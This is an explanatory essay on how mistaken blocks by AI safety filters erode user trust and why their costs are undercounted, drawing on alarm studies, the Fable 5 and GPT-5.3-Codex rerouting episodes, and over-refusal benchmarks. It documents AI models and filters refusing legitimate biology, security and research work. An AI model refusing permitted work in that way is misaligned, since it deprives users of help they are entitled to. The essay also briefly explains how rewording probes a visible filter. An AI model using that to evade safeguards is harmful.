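A mistaken block denies the user an answer or interrupts a job, and it can also change how that person treats later answers and warnings. Psychologists who study alarms divide this kind of trust into compliance, which is what people do when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is what they do while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn to doubt the alarm, and misses should reduce reliance, because people start checking for themselves.

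### An experiment with faulty alarms

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms do more damage than misses. In the experiment, 32 students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control. At the same time, they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read and pressed a key when its value left a permitted range. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them.

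One group had no help, and the other three had an automated aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect, one caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms, and one raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty aids were right on 60% of trials. The researchers told the students beforehand which kind of mistake to expect.

| Group | Failures the aid caught | False alarms | Average response time | Detection score (higher is better) |
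|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect aid | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Aid with false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Aid with misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

Students whose aid raised false alarms but never missed a failure did clearly worse on the gauge than students with no aid, while students whose aid missed failures did about as well as those with no aid. The students who got false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to genuine ones, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid.

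Participants reported a failure after 93% of the genuine alarms and about a third of the false ones. The researchers think participants stopped to check the gauge each time, which slowed them down, and still often misread it because it was hard to read.

Students whose aid gave false alarms also did worse at the joystick tracking task than students with the perfect aid, even in the seconds before any alarm sounded. This suggests that they were also watching the gauge. If false alarms reduced only compliance, they would have left the gauge alone until the aid alerted them. Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms may lead them to dismiss the whole system as unreliable.

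The evidence that false alarms are worse than misses comes mainly from the gauge. Tracking error averaged 243 on the researchers' scale with false alarms and 182 with misses, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Each group had only eight students, and the researchers excluded one from the group with misses for unusually poor tracking.

### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

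Controllers who direct aircraft between airports get an automatic alert when two planes seem likely to come too close. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of these alerts were unnecessary, as were 91% of the warnings that a plane was flying too low. The estimates depend partly on how often controllers responded, so they can't show whether controllers were ignoring alerts that mattered.

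Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested whether frequent false alerts made controllers ignore true ones or respond more slowly. They used records of aircraft tracks around 495 alerts to work out which alerts were true and how controllers had reacted. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower at those centres. Controllers had often changed a plane's course before the alert sounded.

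A conference paper on the same research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), reports that centres with more false alerts didn't have more cases of planes coming too close to each other. It covered only five centres, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The controllers' alerts were right 55% of the time, and the students' aid was right in 40 of its 72 alarms, or 56%. Despite the similar precision, only the students slowed down. The most likely explanation is that controllers are trained professionals who were already watching the planes on radar, so they could dismiss a false alert quickly and often didn't need the true ones. The students had a few minutes' practice and a gauge that was hard to read. False alarms probably do the most damage when the person who receives them can't quickly check them.

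### What carries over to AI filters

In both studies, a person decided how to respond to the alarm, but the filters around AI models usually act on their own flags. A programmer who knows that her question is harmless can check the flag instantly, as a controller can, but she can't dismiss it. The findings on slow or missing responses therefore have little bearing on her. They apply more directly to AI company staff who review flagged accounts, because they are in the position of Axelsson's security officer. If most of the flags they read are false, they might become slower or more careless with the true ones. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI safeguards, and the air traffic study is a reason not to assume it.

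The students could also work out when their aid had been right or wrong, because the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether their own response was correct. But an honest user of an AI model sees only the filter's false positives. When the filter misses a dangerous request, the harm falls on someone else, and when it correctly stops an attacker, she doesn't hear about it. Even if half of the filter's flags are right, the flags on her own work will all be wrong, except for policy blocks, which she may also think are wrong. She is therefore likely to trust the filter less than its precision deserves.

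The finding about reliance seems the most useful for AI. False alarms led the students to keep checking the gauge even while the alarm was silent. Similarly, a user who suspects that a model has been swapped or weakened may check its answers more closely, run the same question twice or search the logs, which takes time even on days when the filter does nothing. How much users check probably depends on whether they can assume that nothing has happened when they see no notice. For a short time in June 2026, some users of Claude Fable 5 could not assume this.

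### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

At launch, Fable 5 notified users when it passed a biology or cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8. When a request was about developing advanced language models, a safeguard instead lowered the quality of the answer without notifying the user. Its purpose was to make it harder to build rival models with Fable 5. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, estimating that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard was the reason.

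Critics objected immediately, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 11 June, two days after launch. The company's statement, which frb1 reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, said that from that week flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologised and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

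The replies that frb1 copied along with the statement are few and self-selected, but they contain two separate complaints. Some users cared most about secrecy. One wrote that Anthropic had burned its trust to the ground, while another approved of the change because silent swaps had made it impossible to benchmark his work. Others cared about the interruptions, which the change would not reduce. One user didn't want an answer from Opus and complained that he now had to stop it, switch back to Fable 5 and try again. Another asked Anthropic to stop the model from "choking" on a security review that it had itself suggested.

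### Why visible safeguards catch more harmless requests

Anthropic had a serious reason for hiding the safeguard. According to its statement, a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one can be targeted more narrowly, which let the company launch quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would cause more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

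Suppose someone wants forbidden help, and one in ten wordings of the request gets past the filter. If the filter shows a notice each time it blocks a request, he can keep rewording until no notice appears. That will take ten attempts on average, and he'll know which one worked. If the filter secretly weakens the answers instead, most of the answers he gets will be poor, and he'll have to test each one to find out which to trust.

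To make the visible filter as hard to beat, the company has to let fewer wordings through, perhaps one in a hundred. It can do this by flagging more requests that resemble the forbidden ones, but some of those requests will be harmless. Anthropic sets a wide safety margin for cybersecurity for the same reason.

Secrecy probably gives less protection against the people this safeguard was meant to stop. A company building a rival model can run the code that Fable 5 suggests and measure whether it works, and it may have the staff to compare answers from several models. A student working alone is more likely to accept a bad answer without checking it. Hiding the safeguard could therefore mislead harmless users more than it stops a well-funded competitor, though Anthropic may have evidence about its attackers that it hasn't published.

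A hidden safeguard also makes users doubt answers it didn't affect. At Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%, the safeguard weakens three answers in 10,000. Suppose another 500 are poor for ordinary reasons, such as a vague question or a mistake by the model. Users see 503 poor answers and can't tell which three the safeguard caused. If making the safeguard visible triples the number of flags, nine requests fall back to Opus with a notice, and six more people are affected. But everyone who got one of the other 500 poor answers knows the safeguard wasn't the cause and can try a better question.

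The figure of 500 and the tripling are invented, and the balance would change if visibility multiplied the flags by a hundred. Most users also had little reason to worry, since Anthropic expected fewer than 0.1% of organisations to be affected. But the example suggests why a safeguard with hardly any false positives could still upset so many people.

The increase in false positives that Anthropic predicted seems to have been small or temporary. By September, Anthropic listed language model development among the subjects with its lowest false positive rates. It published no figures from before and after the change, so the size of the increase is unknown.

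Anthropic also tries to discourage probing by charging for some requests that its filters block before the model has produced anything. It says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The charge covers requests involving biology, attempts to copy the model, and language model development. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts has to pay for all of them, while a user who hits a rare false positive pays for one. That seems a better way to protect a visible safeguard than making it block more requests, although being charged for a mistaken refusal won't help that user's trust.

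### GPT-5.3-Codex and the model name in the logs

OpenAI had a similar dispute four months before Anthropic's. It described GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, OpenAI said that automated monitors would look for signs of suspicious activity, and warned that this might affect developers and security professionals doing cybersecurity work while the company calibrated the system. It did not mention that a flag could move the user to an older model.

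On 12 February a subscriber posted a question on the discussion site Hacker News, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). He had been using the model since the morning, but in the afternoon it became much slower and its answers felt different. He turned on detailed logging and found the name of the older model, GPT-5.2, in a record of a completed response. According to a later comment, the rerouting returned even though the user had verified his identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to prevent it.

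Other users attributed the episode to a bug that had mistakenly flagged people for cybersecurity abuse, and said that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. A few posts can't show how many people the bug affected, and anyone who noticed a slowdown but thought no more about it wouldn't have posted. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and guessed that the servers were busy. He may well have been right. Slowness has many causes, so it is weak evidence that a filter has intervened.

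In the same thread, one user pasted what reads as a message from OpenAI. According to the message, the company planned to add notices to every version of Codex telling people when these checks had rerouted them, with a link to the page where they could apply for trusted access. The user wasn't reassured, and wrote that OpenAI was taking the model away from people through false alarms about cybersecurity.

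OpenAI had added a notice by April, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, which cites the company's documentation.

Anthropic could argue that hiding its safeguard had kept it narrow, but there is no sign that OpenAI's rerouting was narrow while it was hidden from users. A bug in the filter was sending ordinary programmers to a weaker model, and the lack of notice mostly made the bug harder to find. OpenAI's promise to add notices also suggests that it did not think the safeguard needed secrecy to work.

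OpenAI had also angered ChatGPT users by switching their models. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes new safety rules that sent emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more conservative model. Many paying users objected that they were no longer getting the model they had chosen. The switching was a deliberate policy, so a more accurate filter would not have satisfied these users.

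### What a notice can and cannot repair

A notice lets the user respond to a block. If the programmer sees one, she knows to check her answer because it came from a weaker model, and she can stop looking for a fault in her own code. She can also report the mistake. In its June statement, Anthropic asked users to report mistaken flags through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form. When its filters repeatedly block harmless requests, OpenAI asks users for the exact safety message, the model, the time and the request ID. A user who never saw a message can't supply it and has no reason to report anything.

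The wording may matter as well. Some versions of OpenAI's products tell users, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which OpenAI describes as older wording. In a newer message, OpenAI explains that the request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time, and offers a retry with a faster but less capable model. An innocent user would probably resent the newer message less, because it describes a delay instead of her conduct and gives her a choice that the older one doesn't. This is a guess, though, since OpenAI has published no comparison of how users reacted.

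A third message reads "This content can't be shown". The user learns that something has been withheld but not why, so she can't tell whether to rephrase, appeal or give up.

Letting users choose also addresses the complaint from the user who didn't want an answer from Opus. If he turns off automatic switching, he can respond to a flag by editing his message or sending it to a less capable model himself, but he still can't get Fable 5's answer to the flagged message. A notice can restore his confidence that the unflagged answers came from Fable 5, but it doesn't make the filter more accurate, and it draws his attention to each mistaken flag.

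Telling users about a block makes false positives more noticeable, and Dixon and colleagues suspected that false alarms damage trust partly because they are so noticeable. Silence might reduce complaints in the short term, but in both the Fable 5 and the Codex cases, users found out anyway and were angry about the concealment as well as the block. When a downgrade affects someone's work, telling the user is almost certainly the better policy, even if it means somewhat more false positives.

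### What people do when they stop trusting a filter

Some users may switch to another company's product after a mistaken block. The best evidence is Joseph Perla's remark to Axios that Claude's interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on it. His company directs requests to different models, so he hears from customers who are considering a switch, but he also has an interest in their switching. Angry replies on social media are even weaker evidence, because people often threaten to leave a service and then stay. To measure the effect, a company would have to compare the cancellation rates of users who had a mistaken block and similar users who didn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have the data for this, but neither has published such a comparison.

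People may also stop asking about a whole subject. A nurse who twice gets a notice after asking about drug doses might conclude that the model "doesn't do medicine" and never try again, even after the company has fixed the filter. This is conjecture, but avoiding the subject would be a reasonable response for a cautious user, given what the companies tell people. Anthropic advises professional biologists not to use Fable 5. OpenAI suggests that people with cybersecurity questions focus on defence and leave out unnecessary details about how an attack works, and adds that changing the wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed.

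Firmer evidence that people turn protection down comes from older filters. In 2023, Microsoft sensibly advised customers to put Defender's faulty rule in audit mode, where it blocked nothing, but any who did so and forgot to switch it back lost its protection for good. Microsoft's count of impersonation emails showed that mail administrators also weaken protection when they make exceptions for trusted senders. Some presumably made those exceptions after losing genuine mail, though Microsoft's figure doesn't show how many.

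Users of Fable 5 or Codex can't turn the filters off in this way, but they can move their work to a model with weaker safeguards, including one they can download and run themselves. If many people did this because of mistaken blocks, the filters would cover a shrinking share of the world's AI requests. Most of those who left would be harmless, so the immediate danger would be small, but they would lose whatever protection the safeguards gave them, for instance against a malicious web page that tries to take over an AI agent. No published figures show how often people switch for this reason.

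The laboratory and air traffic studies come closest to showing whether people start to ignore true warnings, but their results differ. The students responded to nearly all the true alarms, but slowly. The controllers responded to true alerts no more slowly where false ones were common. The office administrators who received false warnings about malicious links during Microsoft's mail fault in February 2026 were probably somewhere between the two. They could check a link, but not at a glance, and each false warning gave them a reason to put off checking the next one.

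## Why are the costs of false positives undercounted?

AI companies usually describe the burden of their filters with a single figure, such as the share of sessions in which a filter intervened. Even an accurate figure can obscure most of the harm. It averages a biologist who loses nearly every session with a novelist who loses none, and it leaves out everyone who has given up asking. A count of interventions can also overstate the harm, because it includes dangerous requests that the filter was right to stop. But the gaps in the published record mostly make mistaken blocks look less harmful than they are.

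### Blocks that the company intends

In June 2026 an anonymous tester gave Claude Fable 5 fifteen multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects, taken from MMLU, a widely used exam for AI models. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that the filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
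| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked biology questions was about a population of giraffes in which a change in the environment favours the tallest.

The tester reported a false positive rate of 36%, but the rate could be close to zero under the definition in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which excludes blocks that the company intends. At launch, Anthropic meant to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, and all 43 blocks were in biology, chemistry or medicine. On a strict reading of the definition, even blocking a request about giraffes would not count as a false positive.

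Anthropic doesn't always apply its definition so strictly, which can make its progress look greater than it is. When it reported 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives for Fable 5.1, part of the drop came from allowing work that it had intended Fable 5 to block. A block can therefore go uncounted while the policy is in force, and its removal can still count as an improvement when the policy ends.

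The strict definition helps the engineers who train a classifier, because they need to know how often it departs from its instructions. A customer deciding whether to buy the model needs to know how much legitimate work it will block for any reason. Companies could publish both figures.

### Rates per customer, session and profession

McAfee first estimated that its faulty update had affected less than 0.5% of its corporate customers. In *McAfee Cockup*, Judge compared that figure with what happened at his publisher's office, where every computer ran Windows XP. A third of the staff lost a morning's work. Another third used a different antivirus product, and the rest had McAfee but, by luck, had not installed the update.

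Both figures could be right, because McAfee was counting customers. Suppose it had 1,000 business customers, five with 10,000 computers each and 995 with 50 each. If the fault disabled half the computers at the five large customers and no others, it would have hit 0.5% of customers but about 25% of computers.

An average false positive rate over all sessions can hide a much higher rate in one field. Suppose an AI model handles 1,000,000 harmless sessions, 1% of which concern biology, and a safety filter blocks 90% of the biology sessions and 0.1% of the rest. The average false positive rate is then about 1%.

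| | Sessions | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 990 | 0.1% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9,990 | 1.0% |

A company could truthfully report that its filter allows 99% of sessions even if the filter blocks 90% of biologists' sessions. A filter that blocked 1% of everyone's sessions at random would have the same overall block rate, but few people would stop using the model because of it.

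Fable 5's refusals had a similarly uneven effect in the Vals AI tests that *Claude's Benchmark Problems* described. They hardly changed the broad index but sharply lowered the science score.

A count of blocks can also understate how many answers they affect. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that after its built-in fallback passes a request to another model, the system usually sends later messages in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This saves customers from paying for attempts that the filter would probably block again. But those later answers don't carry the marker that records a fallback, because no filter blocked them. If a programmer sends 30 more messages in that hour, 31 answers come from the weaker model, but a count of refusals includes only one. A developer can find the other 30 only by checking which model produced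 each response.

### Nobody learns what a blocked request would have led to

When a filter misses an attack, investigators can trace the damage back to the miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) mentions a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic publishes reports on such cases.

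A mistaken block rarely leaves as much evidence as a harmful answer does. If a filter blocks a researcher's question, the result she might have reached doesn't exist, so nobody can put a value on it. The company can't even be certain the block was a mistake, because it has her request but doesn't know what she would have done with the answer.

Appeals reveal only some false positives. All the ways of reporting a mistaken flag in Anthropic's June statement, which frb1 copied, depend on a user noticing the flag and being willing to spend time on it. To use invented proportions, if half the affected users notice, a tenth of those look for the form, and half of those finish it, a thousand mistaken blocks produce 25 appeals. A company that treated a small number of appeals as a sign of accuracy could therefore be badly wrong. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many appeals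 it receives or upholds.

People can't appeal a block they don't know about, as with silently quarantined mail or Fable 5's hidden safeguard on language model research. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's claim that the hidden safeguard caused very few false positives. The claim may be true, but it rested on the company's own checks.

### People who stop asking

A filter's statistics don't include people who avoid it. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) shows why someone might do so. The writer, a senior product engineer, asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work, as had happened to him before.

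Anthropic offers exemptions through its Cyber Verification Program, but one angry customer objected to the terms. He would have to wait several business days, show an identity document and give up any exemption from Anthropic's data storage, and the company might still turn him down. These are one person's complaints, and Anthropic has good reasons to check who is asking. But an engineer who decides against applying because of those terms won't be counted among the applicants or the rejections. If he takes his security work to another model, that work won't appear in the count of blocked sessions either.

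This can make a filter look more accurate than it is. In the earlier example, suppose that some biologists give up on the model and everyone else carries on as before:

| Share of biology sessions that go elsewhere | Biology sessions left | Overall share of sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Half | 5,000 | 0.55% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.19% |

The filter hasn't changed, and it still blocks nine in ten of the remaining biology sessions. But its overall block rate has fallen by about four-fifths because it drove away the people it blocked most often.

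Anthropic's advice that professional biologists should not use Fable 5 spares them frustration, but it likewise removes from the figures the people whose sessions would raise them. A company can avoid this distortion by running the old and new filters on the same set of requests. That is probably how Anthropic found that its August update cut biology fallbacks by 85%, since it attributes the figure to testing.

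### Percentage cuts without a starting rate

Anthropic announced the 85% cut without giving the rate before or after it. If the old filter blocked 2% of everyday biology questions, an 85% cut would leave 0.3%, or about one in 330. The anonymous tester's results suggest a much higher starting rate. The June filter blocked 32 of 45 questions, or 71%, across high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine. An 85% cut from that rate would still leave about 11% of questions blocked, or one in nine.

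Those 45 exam questions are a small sample, and everyday requests may differ. But a high starting rate is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

The meaning of the 85% also changed between announcements. In August, Anthropic applied it to biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, Anthropic applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, and added that research questions would still go to Opus. Both statements can be accurate only if elementary questions made up nearly all of the earlier fallbacks. A research biologist who read only the August figure might have expected a large improvement and seen almost none.

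Companies can also give a figure for how often a filter blocks what it targets, but none for how often it flags harmless requests. Anthropic reported that its July classifier blocked Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, but said only that it would flag harmless coding requests "more often".

### Increases that are "not statistically significant"

The 0.38-point rise in refusals with Anthropic's 2025 classifiers was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. A sample of 5,000 conversations could have shown such a rise by chance, but the classifiers may still have added refusals.

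A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Under the approximation Anthropic used, the interval is symmetric around the estimate, so if an interval centred on 0.38 percentage points reaches down to zero, it must also reach up to at least 0.76. Over 10 million conversations, the classifiers might therefore have added no refusals, 38,000 or 76,000.

A larger sample would narrow the range. Assuming the unguarded model refuses 1% of conversations, researchers would need about 13,000 conversations with the classifiers and 13,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.38 percentage points. A company with millions of users can easily collect that many.

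The same caution applies to a count of zero. The anonymous tester saw no blocks on 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but that result is compatible with a true block rate of up to about 6%. Such a rate would be high for subjects that have nothing to do with weapons, so 45 questions are too few to support the tester's conclusion that this content was "clean".

### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

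Over-refusal is when a model refuses requests it ought to answer. Researchers have measured it since 2023 with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program that has frozen. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

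*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests a model for over-refusal with 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. A second AI model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of replies with either refusal label, averaged over the two tests.

Modern models do so well on the classic over-refusal tests that their scores barely differ. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found that the classic over-refusal sets were "close to saturated".

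A good score on such a test may not reflect the filters around the model at all. The door-in-the-face experiment recorded blocks by the companies' own classifiers separately from refusals by the models. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it ran those tests without the filters that customers face. OpenAI did the same with Astra. Either result could lead readers to expect fewer interruptions than they would get from the finished product.

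RefusalBench comes closer to professional work. Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 141 protein-design prompts in 47 groups of three. Within each group, the task stays the same but the target becomes riskier. In one group, the model has to design a protein that binds to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents.

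They sent each prompt five times to 19 models in May 2026 through the companies' public APIs, so their results include blocks by filters as well as refusals by the models. They also sent 15 openly harmful prompts that any well-designed model should refuse.

| Model | Share of research prompts refused | Share of harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 9.3% |
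| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 1.3% |

None of these three would suit a careful laboratory. A third of the research prompts concern ordinary human proteins, and Kimi must have refused at least 85% of these to reach an overall refusal rate of 94.9%. DeepSeek helped with almost everything, including the harmful prompts.

Weidener and colleagues score models by subtracting the refusal rate on benign prompts from the refusal rate on dual-use ones, which rewards models that can tell the two apart. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, so its extra refusals must have been to benign ones.

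The researchers also found that safety policy was the stated reason for 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models. They take this as a sign that the refusals depend more on how users reach the model than on the model's judgement of each case. If so, a test that bypasses the filters would have missed many of these refusals.

RefusalBench still undercounts in two ways. Its dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, but its score treats refusing them as correct, so it doesn't count the loss to scientists who do that work. Its headline refusal rate also excludes partial answers. Across all models, 30.2% of replies were refusals, and another 15.8% addressed the task but left out substantial parts of it.

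Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader index on 1 December. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether a model still refuses under common attack techniques. It measures refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones, which should prevent a model from scoring well by refusing everything.

All these scores give each prompt the same weight within its test. A refusal to answer a trivia question counts as much as one that halts a week's work. A set of single questions also can't show how often a filter would interrupt a long task.

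### How antivirus laboratories count false alarms

Independent laboratories have long tested antivirus products on harmless files and published the false alarms alongside the detection rates. To earn Virus Bulletin's VB100 award, a product traditionally had to detect every virus in a set then in circulation without flagging anything in a set of clean files. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, gives each product a usability score, which falls when the product wrongly warns about harmless programs or websites.

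AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, publishes lists of the clean files that each product flagged, with an estimate of how many people use each file. This is the most useful of the three methods for judging harm. The estimates show that McAfee's mistake over svchost.exe is far worse than a mistake over an obscure printer program, whereas a simple count would record each as one false alarm.

These tests can also miss false positives. Laboratories run them at scheduled times, so they would probably have missed an update that McAfee withdrew after five hours. Antivirus companies can also learn to recognise the popular programs that a laboratory is likely to test.

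An AI laboratory could publish a similar list, showing which common harmless requests each product blocks and roughly how many people make them. This list would be harder to compile, because a technician can establish that a file is clean, but whether a request to find a software flaw is harmless depends partly on who is asking.

### How to read Anthropic's billing rule

Anthropic's prices give an indirect clue to where its filters make the most mistakes. When a filter blocks a request through the API before the model has written anything, the customer pays for it only if it falls into certain categories:

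| Reason for the block | Does the customer pay? |
|---|---|
| Biology | Yes |
| Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No |
| Other harms | No |

Anthropic says it charges for the categories where, as of September 2026, it "measures low volumes of false positives". This suggests that it measures more of them in cybersecurity and doesn't want to charge customers for its mistakes.

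But the volume of false positives can be low even when the rate is high. Suppose customers send 10,000 harmless requests about biology in one day and the filter blocks 5% of them, while they send 200,000 harmless requests about programming and it blocks 1%. Biology produces 500 false positives and programming produces 2,000, even though the filter is five times as likely to block a harmless biology request. The billing rule is therefore weak evidence that the biology filter is accurate for people who ask about biology.

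Policy blocks complicate the rule further. Anthropic blocks research biology intentionally, so it doesn't count a vaccine researcher's blocked request as a false positive, and it charges her for the request. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request that included 100,000 tokens of scientific papers would cost her $1. If she has set up a fallback, she also pays for the fallback's answer.

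In every category, if the filter stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and whatever the model had already written. Anthropic says it may change the list of paid categories as it refines its filters, so the list reflects its measurements at one point in time.

### Ways to count better

The most direct way for a company to improve its count is to have qualified people judge a random sample of blocked requests. Suppose a filter blocks 2,000 of every million requests, and reviewers find that 340 of a sample of 400 should have gone through. That is 85%, give or take about 3.5 points, which implies roughly 1,700 mistaken blocks per million requests. If the reviewers count policy blocks separately, the company can report both kinds.

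Reviewing 400 requests at ten minutes each takes 67 hours, and experts in virology or hacking are expensive. Reviewers also see only the text, which may not show whether a penetration tester has her client's permission. They can't review requests from customers whose data the company has promised not to store, or requests that people decided not to send.

To test Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Traffic from other models includes some people who avoid Fable. But if the language model makes the same mistakes as the classifier being tested, it will label some defensive sessions as dangerous and leave them out of the test.

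A company can also run a filter without letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and see how the conversations it would have stopped turn out. This also lets dangerous requests through, which would be reckless for a filter against biological weapons unless another filter stayed in force. Even then, the company wouldn't learn how the requests stopped by that other filter would have turned out.

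Zhang and colleagues describe a method that runs alongside the existing filters. After each reply, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, these self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. They require little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

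A false flag from a self-assessment uses a reviewer's time but doesn't deprive the user of an answer. However, Zhang and colleagues got the 1% figure by comparing Claude's assessments with another classifier's labels, so it leaves out harmless conversations that both wrongly flagged.

Reporting results by profession would show whether the harm falls on a small group, but the company would have to deliberately sample small groups. If biology made up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 5,000 sessions would include only about 50 on biology. Even if the filter blocked none of those 50, the true block rate for biology could still be almost 6%. The company would also have to ask people what they do or infer it from their conversations. Both intrude on privacy, and some people would lie if claiming to be a biologist got them better access. Sorting by subject is easier, but it would group a teenager's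 biology homework with a virologist's research.

Companies could also weight each block by what the user lost. Suppose a filter makes 1,000 mistaken blocks:

| What the user has to do | Blocks | Time lost per block | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a question | 900 | 1 minute | 15 hours |
| Check a weaker model's answer | 90 | 20 minutes | 30 hours |
| Restart a job that stopped overnight | 10 | 9 hours | 90 hours |

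Ten of the 1,000 blocks account for two-thirds of the lost time. A company that counted only blocks would concentrate on the 900 small interruptions. After removing them, it could report a 90% improvement, although users would still lose 120 of the 135 hours.

The company could estimate some of these times from its logs, such as the gap between a stopped job and its restart. It would have to survey users about the rest, and they may exaggerate. Counting hours also leaves out the value of the work. An engineer who gives up on a security fix after one blocked request has lost a minute by this measure, even if an attacker later finds the flaw.

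## How can a mistaken block be told apart from an outage?

A mistaken block and an outage can both leave a user with a blank screen, but they need different responses. In an outage the service has failed, so waiting a few minutes often helps. Waiting rarely helps with a block, because the filter will probably flag the same request again. A developer who mistakes a block for an outage may keep resending the same request, while one who mistakes an outage for a block may rewrite a prompt that had nothing wrong with it.

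| What the user sees | How a filter can cause it | How an outage can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The filter refuses the request and the app shows nothing | The server is down |
| An empty or broken-off answer | The filter clears the text or stops it partway | The connection drops |
| A slow answer | One model declines and a second starts over | Software keeps retrying an overloaded server |
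| A weaker answer | The request goes to a less capable model | The user or the app switches to a model with spare capacity |

A filter is software and can break down, so a mistaken block and an outage can overlap. In 2009, Google's filter ran but gave the wrong verdict on everything. In 2022, the filter in Microsoft's Exchange Server crashed before it could give any verdict.

### Google flags the entire web

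On 31 January 2009, Google attached the warning "This site may harm your computer" to every search result. Google normally shows this warning only for sites on a list of known malicious sites. Virus Bulletin (2009) reports that someone updating the list by hand accidentally added "/", which Google's software treated as matching every web address. The fault lasted about 40 minutes.

When Google mistakenly flagged search results as harmful, anyone who clicked one got an error message instead of the page, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (2009). Slee (2009) described his own experience in *This site may harm your computer??*. He couldn't reach the BBC or Wikipedia from the results, and the page that should have explained the warning showed only "Server Error". He described Google as "basically offline", though the search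 engine was still finding the right pages and the filter was blocking access to them.

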